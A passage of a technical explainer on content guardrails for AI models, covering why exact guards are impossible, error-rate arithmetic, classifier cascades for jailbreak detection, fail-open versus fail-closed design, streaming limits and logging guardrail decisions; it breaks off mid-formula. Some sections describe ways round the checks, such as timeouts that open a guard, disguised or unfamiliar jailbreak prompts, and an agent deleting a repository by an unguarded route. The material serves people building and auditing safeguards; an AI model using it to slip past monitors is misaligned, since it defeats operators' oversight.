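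The harder half of the proof turns an exact guard into an algorithm that decides the policy. The difficulty is that a guard judges an answer together with its prompt, and it only has to be right about answers the model could give to that prompt. The proof therefore finds a suitable prompt for any text w:

1. List every pair of a prompt and a random seed (the number that fixes the model's chance choices) in a set order.
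2. Run the model on each pair until it outputs w. The search always ends, because the model can output any text.
3. Give the guard that prompt together with w. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct.

These steps decide the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact guard. An operator can still avoid one kind of error completely, but a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Any guard for such a policy that decides partly by chance is wrong at least half the time on at least one text.

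A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable. A program can check a text against it in a single pass, taking one step per character. Such a policy can also take some context into account, for example by banning "Falcon" unless the next word is "Heavy".

No guard can perfectly enforce every policy that depends on what a text does. Suppose a company wants to block all code that deletes files and allow the rest. For any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P in isolation and deletes the files if P ever finishes. A perfect guard would block the second program exactly when P finishes, so it could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

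The same problem arises with truth, because Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can separate all the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones, although a program can do this for statements that involve addition but not multiplication. Amer and colleagues also consider texts that do harm through the person who reads them. Their result applies only to an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so it does not apply to persuasion.

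A small change can make a policy decidable. For example, a guard can enforce a ban on code that deletes files within its first million steps by running the code for that many steps in isolation. An operator can also control actions instead of text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitoring program can exactly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees each action before the code carries it out and can stop it. Databricks' *Create and attach a service policy* includes a rule of this kind, which pauses every call to a tool named "delete_repository" until a person approves it. The rule is exact for that tool, but an agent with another way to delete a repository could avoid it.

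A filter can enforce a poor policy exactly. For example, it can block every answer containing the words "Project Falcon" and still pass one that describes the whole project without naming it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so an undecidable policy can still have a very accurate guard. Amer and colleagues show this with a finite set of texts that makes up nearly everything the model produces, say 99.9%. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in that set never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of answers. Nobody could build this guard for a real assistant, because someone would first have to judge every text in the set.

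Real models also have a length limit, so they have finitely many possible answers. In principle, a table with the correct verdict for each answer would be an exact guard, but it would be too large to build. There are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. For an undecidable policy, there is also no single algorithm that can produce the correct table for every length limit.

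A low average error rate gives little protection against people who search for the errors. Suppose attackers send 1 in 1,000 requests and get a forbidden answer 20% of the time, and each forbidden answer causes $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $2 per request, however well the guard handles ordinary answers.

Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule about meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use and the kind of attacker it applies to, rather than promise that a system will "never" output something.

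### When forbidden answers are rare

When few answers break the policy, even a check with a low false positive rate can block more permitted answers than prohibited ones. Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers, of which 500 break the policy. A check with 90% recall catches 450 of them. If it also blocks 2% of the 99,500 permitted answers, it makes 1,990 wrongful blocks. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is then 450 / (450 + 1,990), or 18%. To raise precision to 82% at the same recall, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.1%.

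Adding a second check can help or hurt, depending on how the operator combines the verdicts. The last two rows of this table assume two checks with independent errors, each with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

| Guardrail | Forbidden answers caught | Permitted answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 2% false positive rate | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| One check, 0.1% false positive rate | 450 | About 100 | 82% |
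| Two checks, block if either flags | 495 | About 3,940 | 11% |
| Two checks, block only if both flag | 405 | About 40 | 91% |

Most products use the third arrangement, in which any one check can block. False positives then add up. Five independent checks that each block 2% of permitted answers together block

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

of them, or about 9,560 answers in this example.

Real checks are not independent. Classifiers often learn from overlapping datasets, and many react to the same alarming words, so a harmless question about killing mosquitoes may trigger several at once. The five checks together would block 2% of permitted answers if they all made the same mistakes, and 10% if their mistakes never overlapped. Shared errors therefore reduce wrongful blocks, but they also make additional checks less useful, because a forbidden answer that one check misses is likely to get past the others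 too.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured this overlap for two very different classifiers that detect jailbreaks in prompts. They compared a support vector machine (SVM), which scores a prompt by the words it contains, with Mamba-130M, a small neural network. The overlap was 23% of their errors. Each classifier was wrong on about 4% of prompts, so independent errors would have overlapped by only 2–4%, depending on how one counts. The two therefore shared far more errors than chance would produce, although the researchers take the 23% figure as evidence that they fail on different prompts.

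*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studies graders that score answers against a list of criteria. According to its subtitle, the cheap and expensive graders are "wrong in the same places". Putting one cheap grader in front of low-cost language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

### Rules, classifiers and judges compared

The choice depends mainly on whether the forbidden text has a fixed form. Databricks recommends a model judge for rules about meaning, such as keeping an assistant on topic, and a coded function for rules that must be deterministic or depend on who is calling. In one example, a function lets people push files to GitHub but stops agents from doing so on their behalf. A judge would only add errors here, because the function can read the tool's name and the type of caller directly.

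The speed gap between rules and classifiers has narrowed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that answers with a single token, "allow" or "block". Its median check took 19–25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 60 milliseconds.

Cost differs more. Majhi and colleagues estimated that a million checks would cost less than $0.20 with the SVM on an ordinary processor and $13.54 with a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small language model, on a graphics processor. The estimates assume that a machine handles one prompt at a time, but graphics processors can check many at once, so the real gap may be smaller.

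| | Deterministic filter | Learned classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of meaning | Only listed words and formats | Harms similar to its training examples | Any policy the operator can describe, with errors |
| Repeatability | Same verdict every time | Same verdict with a fixed model and threshold, apart from rounding | Verdicts can change between runs |
| Speed | Usually milliseconds | From a few milliseconds to under 100 for the fast ones | A full model call, longer with written reasoning |
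| Cost | Almost nothing per check | From under $0.20 to about $14 per million checks, by Majhi and colleagues' estimates | Charged for the policy, the text and the verdict on every call |
| Upkeep | New patterns and exceptions | New labels and retraining when the policy changes | Rewording the policy, and retesting after model updates |
| Explanation | The rule that matched | A score | A written reason, which may not be the real cause |

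The type of check that suits a policy can change over time. An operator can start enforcing a new rule quickly with a judge, because the rule only has to be written down. If the judge's verdicts come to follow a consistent pattern, the operator can turn that pattern into a fixed rule, as Meta does with its data labels.

### Cheap checks first

A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every answer, and one that uses more only on answers the first cannot classify with confidence. In the example with 100,000 answers, suppose the first check is a fast classifier with a low threshold that flags 98% of forbidden answers and 5% of permitted ones, and lets the rest through. The second check then receives 490 forbidden answers and 4,975 permitted ones, about 5.5% of the total. If it blocks 92% of those forbidden answers and 2% of the permitted ones, the cascade catches about 450 forbidden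 answers and wrongly blocks about 100 permitted ones. Its precision is 82%, and a single check would need a false positive rate of 0.1% to match that.

At the prices above, an SVM followed by Gemma would also cost less than running Gemma on every answer, at about $0.91 per million answers instead of $13.54.

The weak point is the assumption that the second check will block only 2% of the permitted answers it receives. The first check has already flagged those answers, and the second will flag some of them for the same reason. If it blocked 20% of them, there would be 995 wrongful blocks and precision would drop to 31%.

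Majhi and colleagues built and measured a cascade called GuardChain. It checks prompts, not answers, but the design would be the same for either:

1. Regular expressions look for signs of prompt injection and for shell commands.
2. LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, scores the remaining prompts by their words and format. It blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65 and allows one that scores below 0.35.
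3. Mamba-130M decides the cases in between.

The table gives F1 scores for the cascade and its parts. The "unfamiliar" attacks came from five collections that the researchers kept out of training, and the "disguised" ones contained misspellings, digits in place of letters and invisible characters.

| Attacks | LightGBM alone | Rules and LightGBM | Full cascade | Mamba alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
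| Familiar | 0.968 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.960 |
| Disguised | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.927 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.412 | 0.435 | 0.573 | 0.981 |

On familiar attacks, adding the rules made the result worse, most likely because they blocked harmless prompts before the classifier could assess them. If the rules only block prompts, the published figures imply that the share of harmless prompts blocked rose from about 3% to 18% or more. A first-stage rule should therefore block only when it is almost certainly right and pass everything else to the next stage. For this reason, Fei and colleagues cut their school chatbot's list for immediate blocking to 350 terms.

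The poor results on unfamiliar attacks come from the second stage, LightGBM. Much of the attacks' vocabulary was missing from its training data, and it scored 72% of them low enough to be allowed outright, so they never reached Mamba. A cascade works only if the earlier classifier gives uncertain scores to the inputs it is likely to misclassify. Widening the uncertain range from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, but most of the attacks still got through.

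Mamba scored 0.981 on a test in which 97% of the prompts were attacks. A system that blocked everything would score 0.985. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it wrongly blocked about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts.

The full cascade was also slower than Mamba alone, taking 33 milliseconds per familiar prompt compared with 24. But it was cheaper, even on the unfamiliar attacks, where it used Mamba most often. There it cost an estimated $3.58 per million prompts, compared with $6.80 for Mamba alone. An operator who can afford to run the better model on every prompt should test that option before building a cascade.

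Other cascades have done better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews work on probes, which are tiny classifiers that read a language model's internal state. In one system it covers, a probe selected which texts a language model should check. The combination kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the probe alone.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used small models to mark students' work and passed the uncertain cases to large ones. This cut costs by 49–81% and the median time by 61–82%, depending on the model family. For two of the three families, the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. This kind of cascade is riskier for stopping attacks than for marking students' work, because attackers can look for texts that the first check confidently gets wrong.

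### Setting the order

Databricks gives each policy a rank. Policies run from lowest rank to highest on requests, and in the reverse order on answers. If a policy denies a request or answer, policies at later ranks don't run.

Policies with the same rank run in two stages. First, all the model judges that can block run at the same time, so three judges that take 300, 500 and 800 milliseconds add about 800 milliseconds rather than 1,600. The operator pays for all three, even if the fastest one denies. If none denies, the coded functions, outside vendors' guardrails and the pattern filter then run one after another.

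Among policies with the same rank, compute-heavy judges run before lightweight rules, which is the reverse of a cascade. An operator who wants the rules to run first has to give them a different rank.

The order matters most for masking. If the pattern filter replaces a Social Security number with [US_SSN] before the text reaches a judge, the judge's model never receives the number. Databricks recommends this order and advises telling the judge to ignore the placeholders, since it might otherwise flag text the filter has already masked.

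Because the order reverses for answers, a filter with a single rank cannot run before the judge on both requests and answers. An operator can instead attach the filter twice, at rank 1 for requests and rank 3 for answers, with the judge at rank 2 for both. If the filter and the judge shared a rank, the judge would receive the unmasked number.

Ranks also determine which text reaches outside vendors. Coded functions and vendors' guardrails at the same rank all run, even if one of them denies the request, so a vendor could receive confidential text that the company's own rule had blocked. Databricks advises giving the rule a rank that runs earlier. The AI company Writer gives similar advice for its own platform, where a built-in filter for sensitive data needs the lowest priority number to run before an outside guardrail.

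### Failing open or failing closed

Databricks fails closed, so a crash, a timeout or a missing field in a policy blocks the request or answer. This also applies to outside guardrails, so if a vendor's service goes down, the company's assistant stops answering.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, instead completed requests without filtering when the filter was down or too slow, according to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*. The response then included an error message with the words "the contents are not filtered". An application could check for that error and withhold the answer, but one that ignored it failed open.

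Whether the check should fail open or closed depends on how often forbidden answers occur and how much harm they do. Suppose the check fails at random on 100 of the 100,000 answers. On average, 0.5 of these are forbidden and 99.5 are permitted. Failing open adds 0.5 misses to the 50 that the check already makes, while failing closed adds 99.5 wrongful blocks. Failing closed is therefore worth it only if a miss is at least 199 times as harmful as a wrongful block. That could easily be true of a leaked medical record, but not of a swear word.

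An attacker who learns that long or strange texts make the check time out can deliberately use them to get past a guardrail that fails open, so a guardrail against deliberate attacks should normally fail closed. *Persona Guardrail* prevents one such attack by rejecting prompts that are too long for it to check. These made up 2.1% of its production traffic, so if most of them were harmless, rejecting them would by itself produce a false positive rate as high as that of the check in the example.

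If a judge times out, an operator can also have the system fall back on the simpler pattern filter and release the answer only if it passes that filter and the topic is low-risk.

Failing closed protects only the requests that reach the check. Databricks' policies don't run on some older types of request, even when an operator has attached them to the service. These requests in effect fail open without an error, and Databricks warns that a successful response to one doesn't mean that a policy evaluated it.

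### Why a streamed answer cannot be recalled

When an assistant streams its answer, a check can stop only text that the system hasn't yet sent to the user's device. The assistant can later delete sent text from the screen, but by then the user may have read or copied it, or another program may have acted on it.

Even a simple rule is harder to apply to a stream, because a forbidden phrase can start in one chunk and end in another. A filter that scanned each chunk separately would miss it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes a filter that remembers how far each pattern has matched. Its policies block an answer when two patterns have both appeared anywhere in it. In one example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape", and the model sends four chunks:

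1. "color" matches the first pattern for the moment, but the second hasn't appeared, so the filter releases the chunk.
2. "s" and a space turn the word into "colors", which is no longer a match. The filter releases the chunk.
3. "color" and a space match the first pattern for good. The filter releases the chunk.
4. "shape" matches the second pattern, so the filter withholds the chunk and ends the answer.

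Frost proves that this filter always makes the same decision as one that rescans the whole answer before releasing each chunk, and their decisions matched in all of about 202,000 test cases. The new filter is faster on long answers in small chunks. For 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, it took 30 milliseconds and rescanning took 97. With chunks of 512 characters, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29.

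The guarantee covers only the written patterns, and Frost does not claim that they capture everything harmful. The filter also withholds only the chunk that completes a match. If a pattern describes a 16-digit card number and the model sends it four digits at a time, the user will already have received the first twelve digits.

Databricks reduces this risk by holding back a short piece of text at the end of each release. By default, it checks the output after every few hundred new characters, rereading up to about 16,000 characters of recent text each time, and then releases what passed. If a policy denies the output, the stream ends with a notice, but the user keeps the text already released. If the filter needs to mask something the user already has, it can only end the stream with an error.

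Model judges use a lot of compute when they reread the answer so far at each check. If a judge checks an 8,000-character answer every 400 characters, it makes 20 calls and reads 84,000 characters in total, more than ten times the length of the answer. It also reads the policy text on every call.

Other products release text sooner. In the asynchronous mode of AWS's guardrails, the user receives each chunk immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds a violation, the guardrail blocks only the text that comes afterward. Masking doesn't work in this mode. Portkey, another gateway between applications and models, checks a streamed answer only after the stream has ended. It then reports the results and leaves the application to handle them.

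| Setting | What the user may already have when a check flags the answer |
|---|---|
| Databricks, full response evaluation | Nothing |
| Databricks, streaming evaluation (the default) | Everything released after earlier checks |
| AWS, asynchronous mode | Everything sent before the scan found the violation |
| Portkey, streamed answers | The whole answer |

Of these settings, only waiting for the full response keeps all of a forbidden answer from the user, but nothing appears until the model has finished. In Databricks, if one output policy requires the full response, all the output policies on that request wait for it, even if the policy that requires it is only in log mode. An operator who tests a new policy in log mode with this setting could therefore delay every streamed answer, even though the policy doesn't block any of them.

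Researchers are trying to make checks on unfinished answers more reliable. *SentGuard* (2026) checks complete sentences while the model is still writing, and argues that checks on single tokens are unstable because they act on fragments of meaning. *StreamGuard*, described in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be and can stop it before anything forbidden appears. It missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable guard that waits for the violation. But a guard that acts on a forecast can also cut off an answer that would have turned out harmless, such as a description of a scam that ends with advice on how to avoid it.

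Agents can take actions that cannot be undone. A policy that checks only what a tool returns acts after the tool has run, and Databricks warns that blocking the result cannot undo the tool's effects. To prevent an agent from sending an email or deleting a file, the policy has to check the instruction before the tool receives it.

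## Recording guardrail decisions as events

When a guardrail withholds or changes an answer, someone may later need to find out why. A log line that reads "blocked" doesn't show whether the guardrail stopped the question or the answer, which policy it applied, or whether that policy has changed since. Repeating the request may not explain the decision, since a model judge's verdict can change. A guardrail event stores each of these facts in its own named field, so that a program can search and count them.

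Many products write their events in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do as they run. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation, such as a search or a call to a model. The spans from one request form a trace. A span can carry attributes, which are named values, and events, which are smaller records with their own timestamps. OpenTelemetry also publishes semantic conventions, which are standard names for attributes, so one dashboard can read data from many products.

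### What to record

| Field | What it helps someone find out |
|---|---|
| Time | Which settings were live |
| Request identifier | Which question, documents and answer the decision belongs to |
| Target | Whether the check examined a question, a document, a tool call or an answer |
| Policy and version | How the rule was worded at the time |
| Detector and version | Which program or model applied the rule |
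| Verdict | Whether the text passed, and whether the system enforced the decision |
| Category | What kind of violation the check found |
| Score and threshold | How close the decision was |
| Reason | What triggered the verdict |
| Labels and tags in force | Why this policy applied to this request |
| Latency | How long the user waited for the check |

The policy and the detector need separate version numbers because either can change without the other, as happens when AWS updates its filters. If the vendor doesn't publish a version number, the date is the best substitute.

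The event should copy the labels instead of only pointing to the document, since someone may relabel the document later. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have no standard field for the sensitivity of captured content. Operators can add their own field, and a change to the standard in June 2026 should make this easier. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), programs will be able to attach an attribute to a context once, and every record they write in that context will inherit it. A gateway could attach the tag "health" at the start of a request, and every later span would carry it. Programming libraries still have to add the feature.

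### A masked card number

Suppose the purchasing manager asks which card the firm used to pay a supplier's deposit. The search finds an invoice labelled Confidential, and the model's draft includes the full card number. This invented trace gives times in milliseconds from the start of the request:

```
Request                            0–2,310
├─ Check question: payment-cards   4–6            allowed
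├─ Search company files            8–190
├─ Model writes draft              195–2,290
└─ Check answer: payment-cards     2,292–2,295    masked
```

The last check writes this event:

```
time         2026-12-01T09:14:07.395Z
trace_id     a3f1c09e5b7d42e8916c0d4fb2e7a815
span_id      6d20b8f14ce9a357
target       answer
policy       payment-cards, version 12
detector     card-pattern-luhn, version 3.4
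verdict      masked
enforced     yes
category     payment card
matches      1
score        none (fixed rule)
reason       FORMAT_AND_CHECKSUM
labels       Confidential
tags         purchasing
latency_ms   3
```

The event doesn't contain the card number. If the manager complains that the filter hid an order number, an engineer can find the request by its trace identifier and see that version 3.4 of the detector masked one match based only on its format and checksum. About one order number in ten passes that checksum, so the complaint is plausible, and the engineer knows which rule to change. The trace also shows that the check took 3 of the 2,310 milliseconds, so removing it wouldn't make the assistant noticeably faster.

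### The OpenTelemetry proposal

In December 2025, contributors to OpenTelemetry proposed a standard way to record guardrail decisions. The proposal adds a span called apply_guardrail for each check and an event for each problem the check finds.

Microsoft already ships a version of this design for its agents. The guardrail's span should sit under the span of the operation it protects, such as a model call or a tool call. If several guardrails check the same operation, each can have its own span. In Microsoft's code example, a check on a prompt runs like this:

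1. The program opens a span that names the service doing the check, "Azure Content Safety", and the target, the model's input. It sets the decision to ALLOW.
2. The check finds hate speech, and the program records a finding with high severity and a score of 0.95.
3. The program changes the decision to DENY and adds the reason "Blocked by policy".

Setting the decision to ALLOW before the check finishes seems risky. If the check crashed after that first step, the span could still show ALLOW even though the check never reached a decision. Leaving the decision empty until the check finishes would be safer. Microsoft's JavaScript version can also record errors and cancellations, so anyone counting passes should exclude spans with an error.

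ALLOW and DENY don't cover masking, where the user gets only part of the text. Microsoft's format has an optional field for the text after the guardrail changes it, but for privacy reasons an operator may not want to store that text. A separate verdict for changed text, as in the card example, would record the masking without storing the text.

People discussing the proposal also debated whether to separate the service that evaluates a text from the policy it applies. One service can apply many policies, and a company may replace the service while keeping the policy. If a single field held both, a jump in blocks after the service was replaced would look like the effect of a new policy. The distinction can seem pointless for a word list, which is both the rule and the means of checking it. Microsoft records the service in the span, and each finding can include the policy's identifier, name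 and version, according to Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*. A finding can also have its own decision, which helps when one check applies several policies and only one of them requires a block.

The proposal was still a draft in May 2026 and does not appear to have become part of the standard since. In June, OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, and its *Moved* page now redirects readers there. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the official list of what moved, has no guardrail attributes, and its nine named operations don't include apply_guardrail. Both could have been added to the new repository later, but TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that the repository had no official release by 21 August. TrueFoundry's overview of the repository covers model calls, agents, tools and evaluator results, but not guardrail decisions.

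The fields for evaluator results are the closest substitute for a guardrail event. They hold the name of an evaluation, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. They don't record what the system then did with the answer, and recording that is the main purpose of a guardrail event.

Products may still use apply_guardrail, since OpenTelemetry permits custom operation names when none of its predefined names applies. But NVIDIA's guardrail software uses "guardrails" as the operation name for the whole request, so a search for one name would miss records that use the other. A company that runs products using both has to write its own mapping between the names.

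OpenTelemetry also deprecated span events in March 2026, as Datadog notes, and both Microsoft's findings and Databricks' policy records are span events. Existing records remain usable, but a company building its own format should give every guardrail event a trace identifier and a span identifier so that the event still makes sense if it is stored apart from its span.

### What three products record

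NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes two engines for its NeMo Guardrails software. The default, LLMRails, builds spans from an internal log after the request has finished. The newer, experimental engine, IORails, creates them while the request runs. Databricks' *Unified trace table schema reference* describes a table in which each row is a span that can hold a list of policy events. The table below compares the documented fields.

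| | Microsoft | NVIDIA IORails | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | One span per check, plus one event per finding | One span per rail that runs | One event per policy and phase |
| Check passes | Decision is ALLOW | The "rail.stop" field is missing | Action is ALLOW |
| Check blocks | Decision is DENY | "rail.stop" is true | Action is DENY |
| Reason for a block | Optional | Only if the operator stores message content | Only in log mode |
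| Policy version | Optional | No field | No field |
| Score | Optional | No field | No field |
| Text of messages | Off unless the operator opts in | Off unless the operator opts in | Fields for the full request and response |

Microsoft's format comes closest to including all the useful fields listed, but many of them are optional, so a program can follow the format and still record very little. A finding requires only a category and a severity.

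Databricks doesn't record the policy version, but this is easy to work around for custom policies. Databricks identifies these by the full name of the function that implements them, so a company can put the version in the name, such as "card_policy_v12", and create a new function for every change. If engineers edited the old function instead, events from before and after the edit would look the same.

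Masking is harder to find in Databricks' records because the action is always ALLOW, DENY or ASK, with no value for changed text. An answer sent with a masked card number could therefore have the same action as one the filter left unchanged. An operator who wants to count masks may have to search the stored answers for placeholders.

Databricks also copies a policy's name and action to the request's main span, but only when the policy blocks the request or asks for approval. Support staff can use these two attributes to find every blocked request quickly. For tool calls, an error field distinguishes a policy denial from a failure of the tool itself, so engineers don't try to debug a working tool.

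### Showing that a check ran

A system can log an event for every policy check or only for every violation. If it checks 1,000 answers against four policies each and finds 12 violations, the first design produces 4,000 events and the second produces 12.

A serious weakness of the smaller log is that administrators can't tell whether an answer without an event passed all four checks or the checks never ran. When Microsoft's code failed to apply label rules to two Outlook folders in early 2026, a log of violations alone could have looked like a few weeks with few violations. If every evaluation had been logged, administrators could have noticed requests with no policy event.

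Databricks records every evaluation, including those that end in ALLOW. Microsoft's design also records passes if the program opens a span for each check, because a span with no findings still shows that the check took place. NVIDIA's rails record passes too, but only as spans without a "rail.stop" field, so a search for "rail.stop = false" in IORails data would find nothing.

Even these logs can have gaps for ordinary reasons:

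- After a denial in Databricks, the policies at later ranks leave no event. Netskope's *Policy Actions* describes the same effect in another company's gateway, where an explicit "Allow" also ends the evaluation. A broad "Allow" rule near the top can therefore keep later policies out of the log.
- Databricks limits the number of events per span and counts those it drops. An auditor should check that this count is zero before concluding that a policy didn't run.
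- NVIDIA's library discards every IORails span without warning if the application hasn't set up an OpenTelemetry component called a TracerProvider. IORails also has a synchronous function for running checks alone, and that function never produces spans.

An engineer can catch the last kind of gap by sending a harmless message and confirming that the log contains a pass for each policy that should have run.

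Recording every pass takes a lot of storage, and companies often keep only a sample of their traces. Datadog describes a guide with example settings that keep traces with errors or long delays and a random share of the rest, cutting the volume by about 98%. A blocked answer may be neither slow nor an error, so if the system sampled blocks like ordinary requests, it might keep only 2% of them. The operator needs an extra rule that keeps every trace with a block or a mask. The system can sample passes if it counts them first, just as the guide's setup calculates measures of service health before sampling.

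Counters can also lose detail. OpenTelemetry limits how many combinations of attributes a counter can track, and once a counter exceeds the limit, it puts any new combinations into one overflow group. The total stays correct, but the entries in that group lose all their attributes. An operator who counts verdicts by policy and by user could exceed the limit because there are so many users, and then lose policy names as well. For this reason, user identifiers belong in the events rather than the counters.

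### Log mode

Databricks calls log mode a dry run. The system changes the enforced action to ALLOW and adds the original verdict to the event. This is how a rule that blocks card numbers might appear in each mode:

| Field | Enforced | Dry run |
|---|---|---|
| Action | DENY | ALLOW |
| Dry-run action | Missing | DENY |
| Dry-run reason | Missing | "Payment card number" |
| Blocking policy on the main span | Name of the rule | Missing |

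A search for ALLOW also returns messages that a dry-run policy would have blocked, so a count of passes has to exclude events that have a dry-run action. If the policy masks text, another field holds the message as the policy would have rewritten it, so a reviewer can check whether the mask covered the entire number.

A dry run doesn't reproduce all the effects of enforcing a policy. An enforced denial stops later policies from running, while a dry-run denial lets the request continue to them. When the operator starts enforcing the new policy, the later policies' event counts may fall even though those policies haven't changed. Masking can also change later results. During a dry run, a card number stays in the text, so a model judge at a later rank receives it and may flag it. Once masking is enforced, the judge receives a placeholder instead. An operator can avoid confusion by switching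 on one policy at a time and comparing the events before and after.

Netskope's equivalent of log mode, "Monitor", logs the activity and passes the request to the next policy. In both products the forbidden text still goes out unless another policy stops it, so log mode is a poor choice for data that must not leak even during a trial.

### Keeping the log from leaking

A guardrail may mask a card number in an answer while the log keeps the original. Databricks' trace table has fields for the full request and response, and for the arguments and results of tool calls. If a user types a card number, the stored request may contain it even though the filter removed it before the text reached the model. To check for this, the operator should send an invented number through each masking policy and search the table for it. A dry run stores more, because the rewritten message may contain names or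 medical details that the policy wasn't designed to mask.

OpenTelemetry warns that stored messages are likely to contain personal data. NVIDIA turns off storage of prompts and answers by default. If an operator turns it on for IORails, the log includes the messages, the text each rail examined and the reason for any block. When a request is blocked, the main span holds the refusal the user received, but the output rail's span holds the rail's inputs, which would normally include the draft answer. An environment variable overrides the storage setting in the configuration file, so an engineer could read "false" in the file while the system is storing every message.

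NVIDIA treats the reason for a block as content, which is sensible because a free-text reason can reveal the information being protected. For example, a model judge might write "The answer states that Maria Lopez has HIV". But if the operator turns off content logging, the log omits the reason for every block. Fixed codes avoid this trade-off. Microsoft's findings can include short notes such as "pattern:ssn" and "count:3", and its rules forbid personal data in them. NVIDIA also removes search terms and passwords from the addresses of outgoing web requests, and records the type of an error without its message.

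Some companies store the messages and use another filter to mask sensitive data before it reaches the log. That filter can also fail. In August 2026 Datadog reported a bug in the redaction component of the OpenTelemetry Collector, a widely used program that receives and forwards telemetry. The component applied its patterns in a random order, which could leave part of a value unmasked on some runs. Suppose one pattern masks 16 digits in a row and another masks nine. Running the longer pattern first masks a whole card number, but running the shorter one first leaves seven digits that neither pattern matches. The developers fixed the bug by applying patterns in the order the operator lists them, so the operator now has to put the longer pattern first.

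A filter also has to cover every place where messages are recorded. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, existing tools should keep their old format unless a user opts in to the new one. IORails writes messages as attributes in one format and as span events in the other, so a filter that cleans only attributes would miss messages in the events. Datadog describes a proposal, accepted by OpenTelemetry in May 2026, that would let a pipeline redact data according to a declared sensitivity for each attribute. This could protect the message fields in both formats if someone has declared them sensitive. It would not distinguish a prompt containing a diagnosis from one containing nothing sensitive, because both use the same attribute.

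Another common idea is to store a hash of the sensitive value. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and nobody can run it backwards. The same number always produces the same hash, so an investigator could tell that two events involved the same Social Security number without reading it. But there are only a billion nine-digit numbers. Someone with a copy of the log can hash every one of them and look for a match. At 100 million hashes per second, this takes

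10⁹ / 10⁸ = 10 seconds.

Card numbers are longer, but logs often keep some of the digits. If the log has the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, six are unknown, which leaves a million possibilities. The Luhn checksum rules out nine in ten, leaving 100,000. Short answers are also easy to guess, since an attacker could hash "Yes, since 2019" and the same sentence with every other year.

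Adding a random string, called a salt, to each value before hashing it doesn't solve the problem if the log stores the salt too, because the attacker can repeat the search for each record. A keyed hash is better because it mixes a secret key into the calculation, and nobody can test a guess without the key. The company has to keep the key away from the log and from most of the people who read it. Equal numbers still give equal results under the same key, so the log still reveals which events involve the same person. If the company changes the key every month, events can be linked this way only within the same month. If nobody needs to link events, it is enough to log the category and the number of matches, without a hash.

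Access to the log should follow the labels on the text it contains. If derived text inherits the restrictions of its sources, a stored prompt needs at least the protection of the strictest document in it. A single table for the whole company would then mix records that no single group of staff may read in full, like the clinic's combined chart and bill. The company can divide the log instead. Support staff and engineers can read the decision fields, which contain no message text, and a small group can look up the text of a particular request by its identifier when an investigation requires it. The system should record each lookup.

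Dividing the log also lets the company delete message text and keep the decisions for longer. The text might be useful for a few weeks, while users are still reporting problems. When the company deletes it, it has to delete every copy. OpenTelemetry makes it easy to send the same trace to several systems, so a prompt deleted from the company's own table may remain with an outside monitoring vendor.

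## Measuring a guardrail from its records

A guardrail event records a verdict, but someone has to read the text to tell whether the verdict was right.

In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, the check blocked 2,440, of which 450 were forbidden and 1,990 permitted. It passed 97,560, including 50 forbidden ones. The operator's log would contain only the totals, 2,440 and 97,560.

### Precision from the blocks

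Precision is fairly easy to estimate because the log lists every block. If reviewers read a random sample of 400 of the 2,440 blocks, they should find that about 18% were correct, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

The reviewers need enough context to judge each text, such as the question an assistant was answering. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the default moderation service of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. They read 1,000 flagged posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They agreed with 90.9% of the flags on posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of those on replies, which they read without the rest of the thread.

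The 83.7% also depends on how the researchers chose the posts. They sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky had applied "porn" 7.4 million times and "threat" fewer than 12,000 times. Weighting each label's precision by how often Bluesky used it gives about 95%. An operator who reviews the same number of blocks from every policy needs the same weighting to get an overall figure.

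### Why recall is harder

To find misses, reviewers have to read answers that passed, and nearly all of those are fine. A random sample of 1,000 from the 97,560 would contain no forbidden answers about 60% of the time and exactly one about 31% of the time.

Finding none still gives an upper limit. If a share p of the passed answers is forbidden, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

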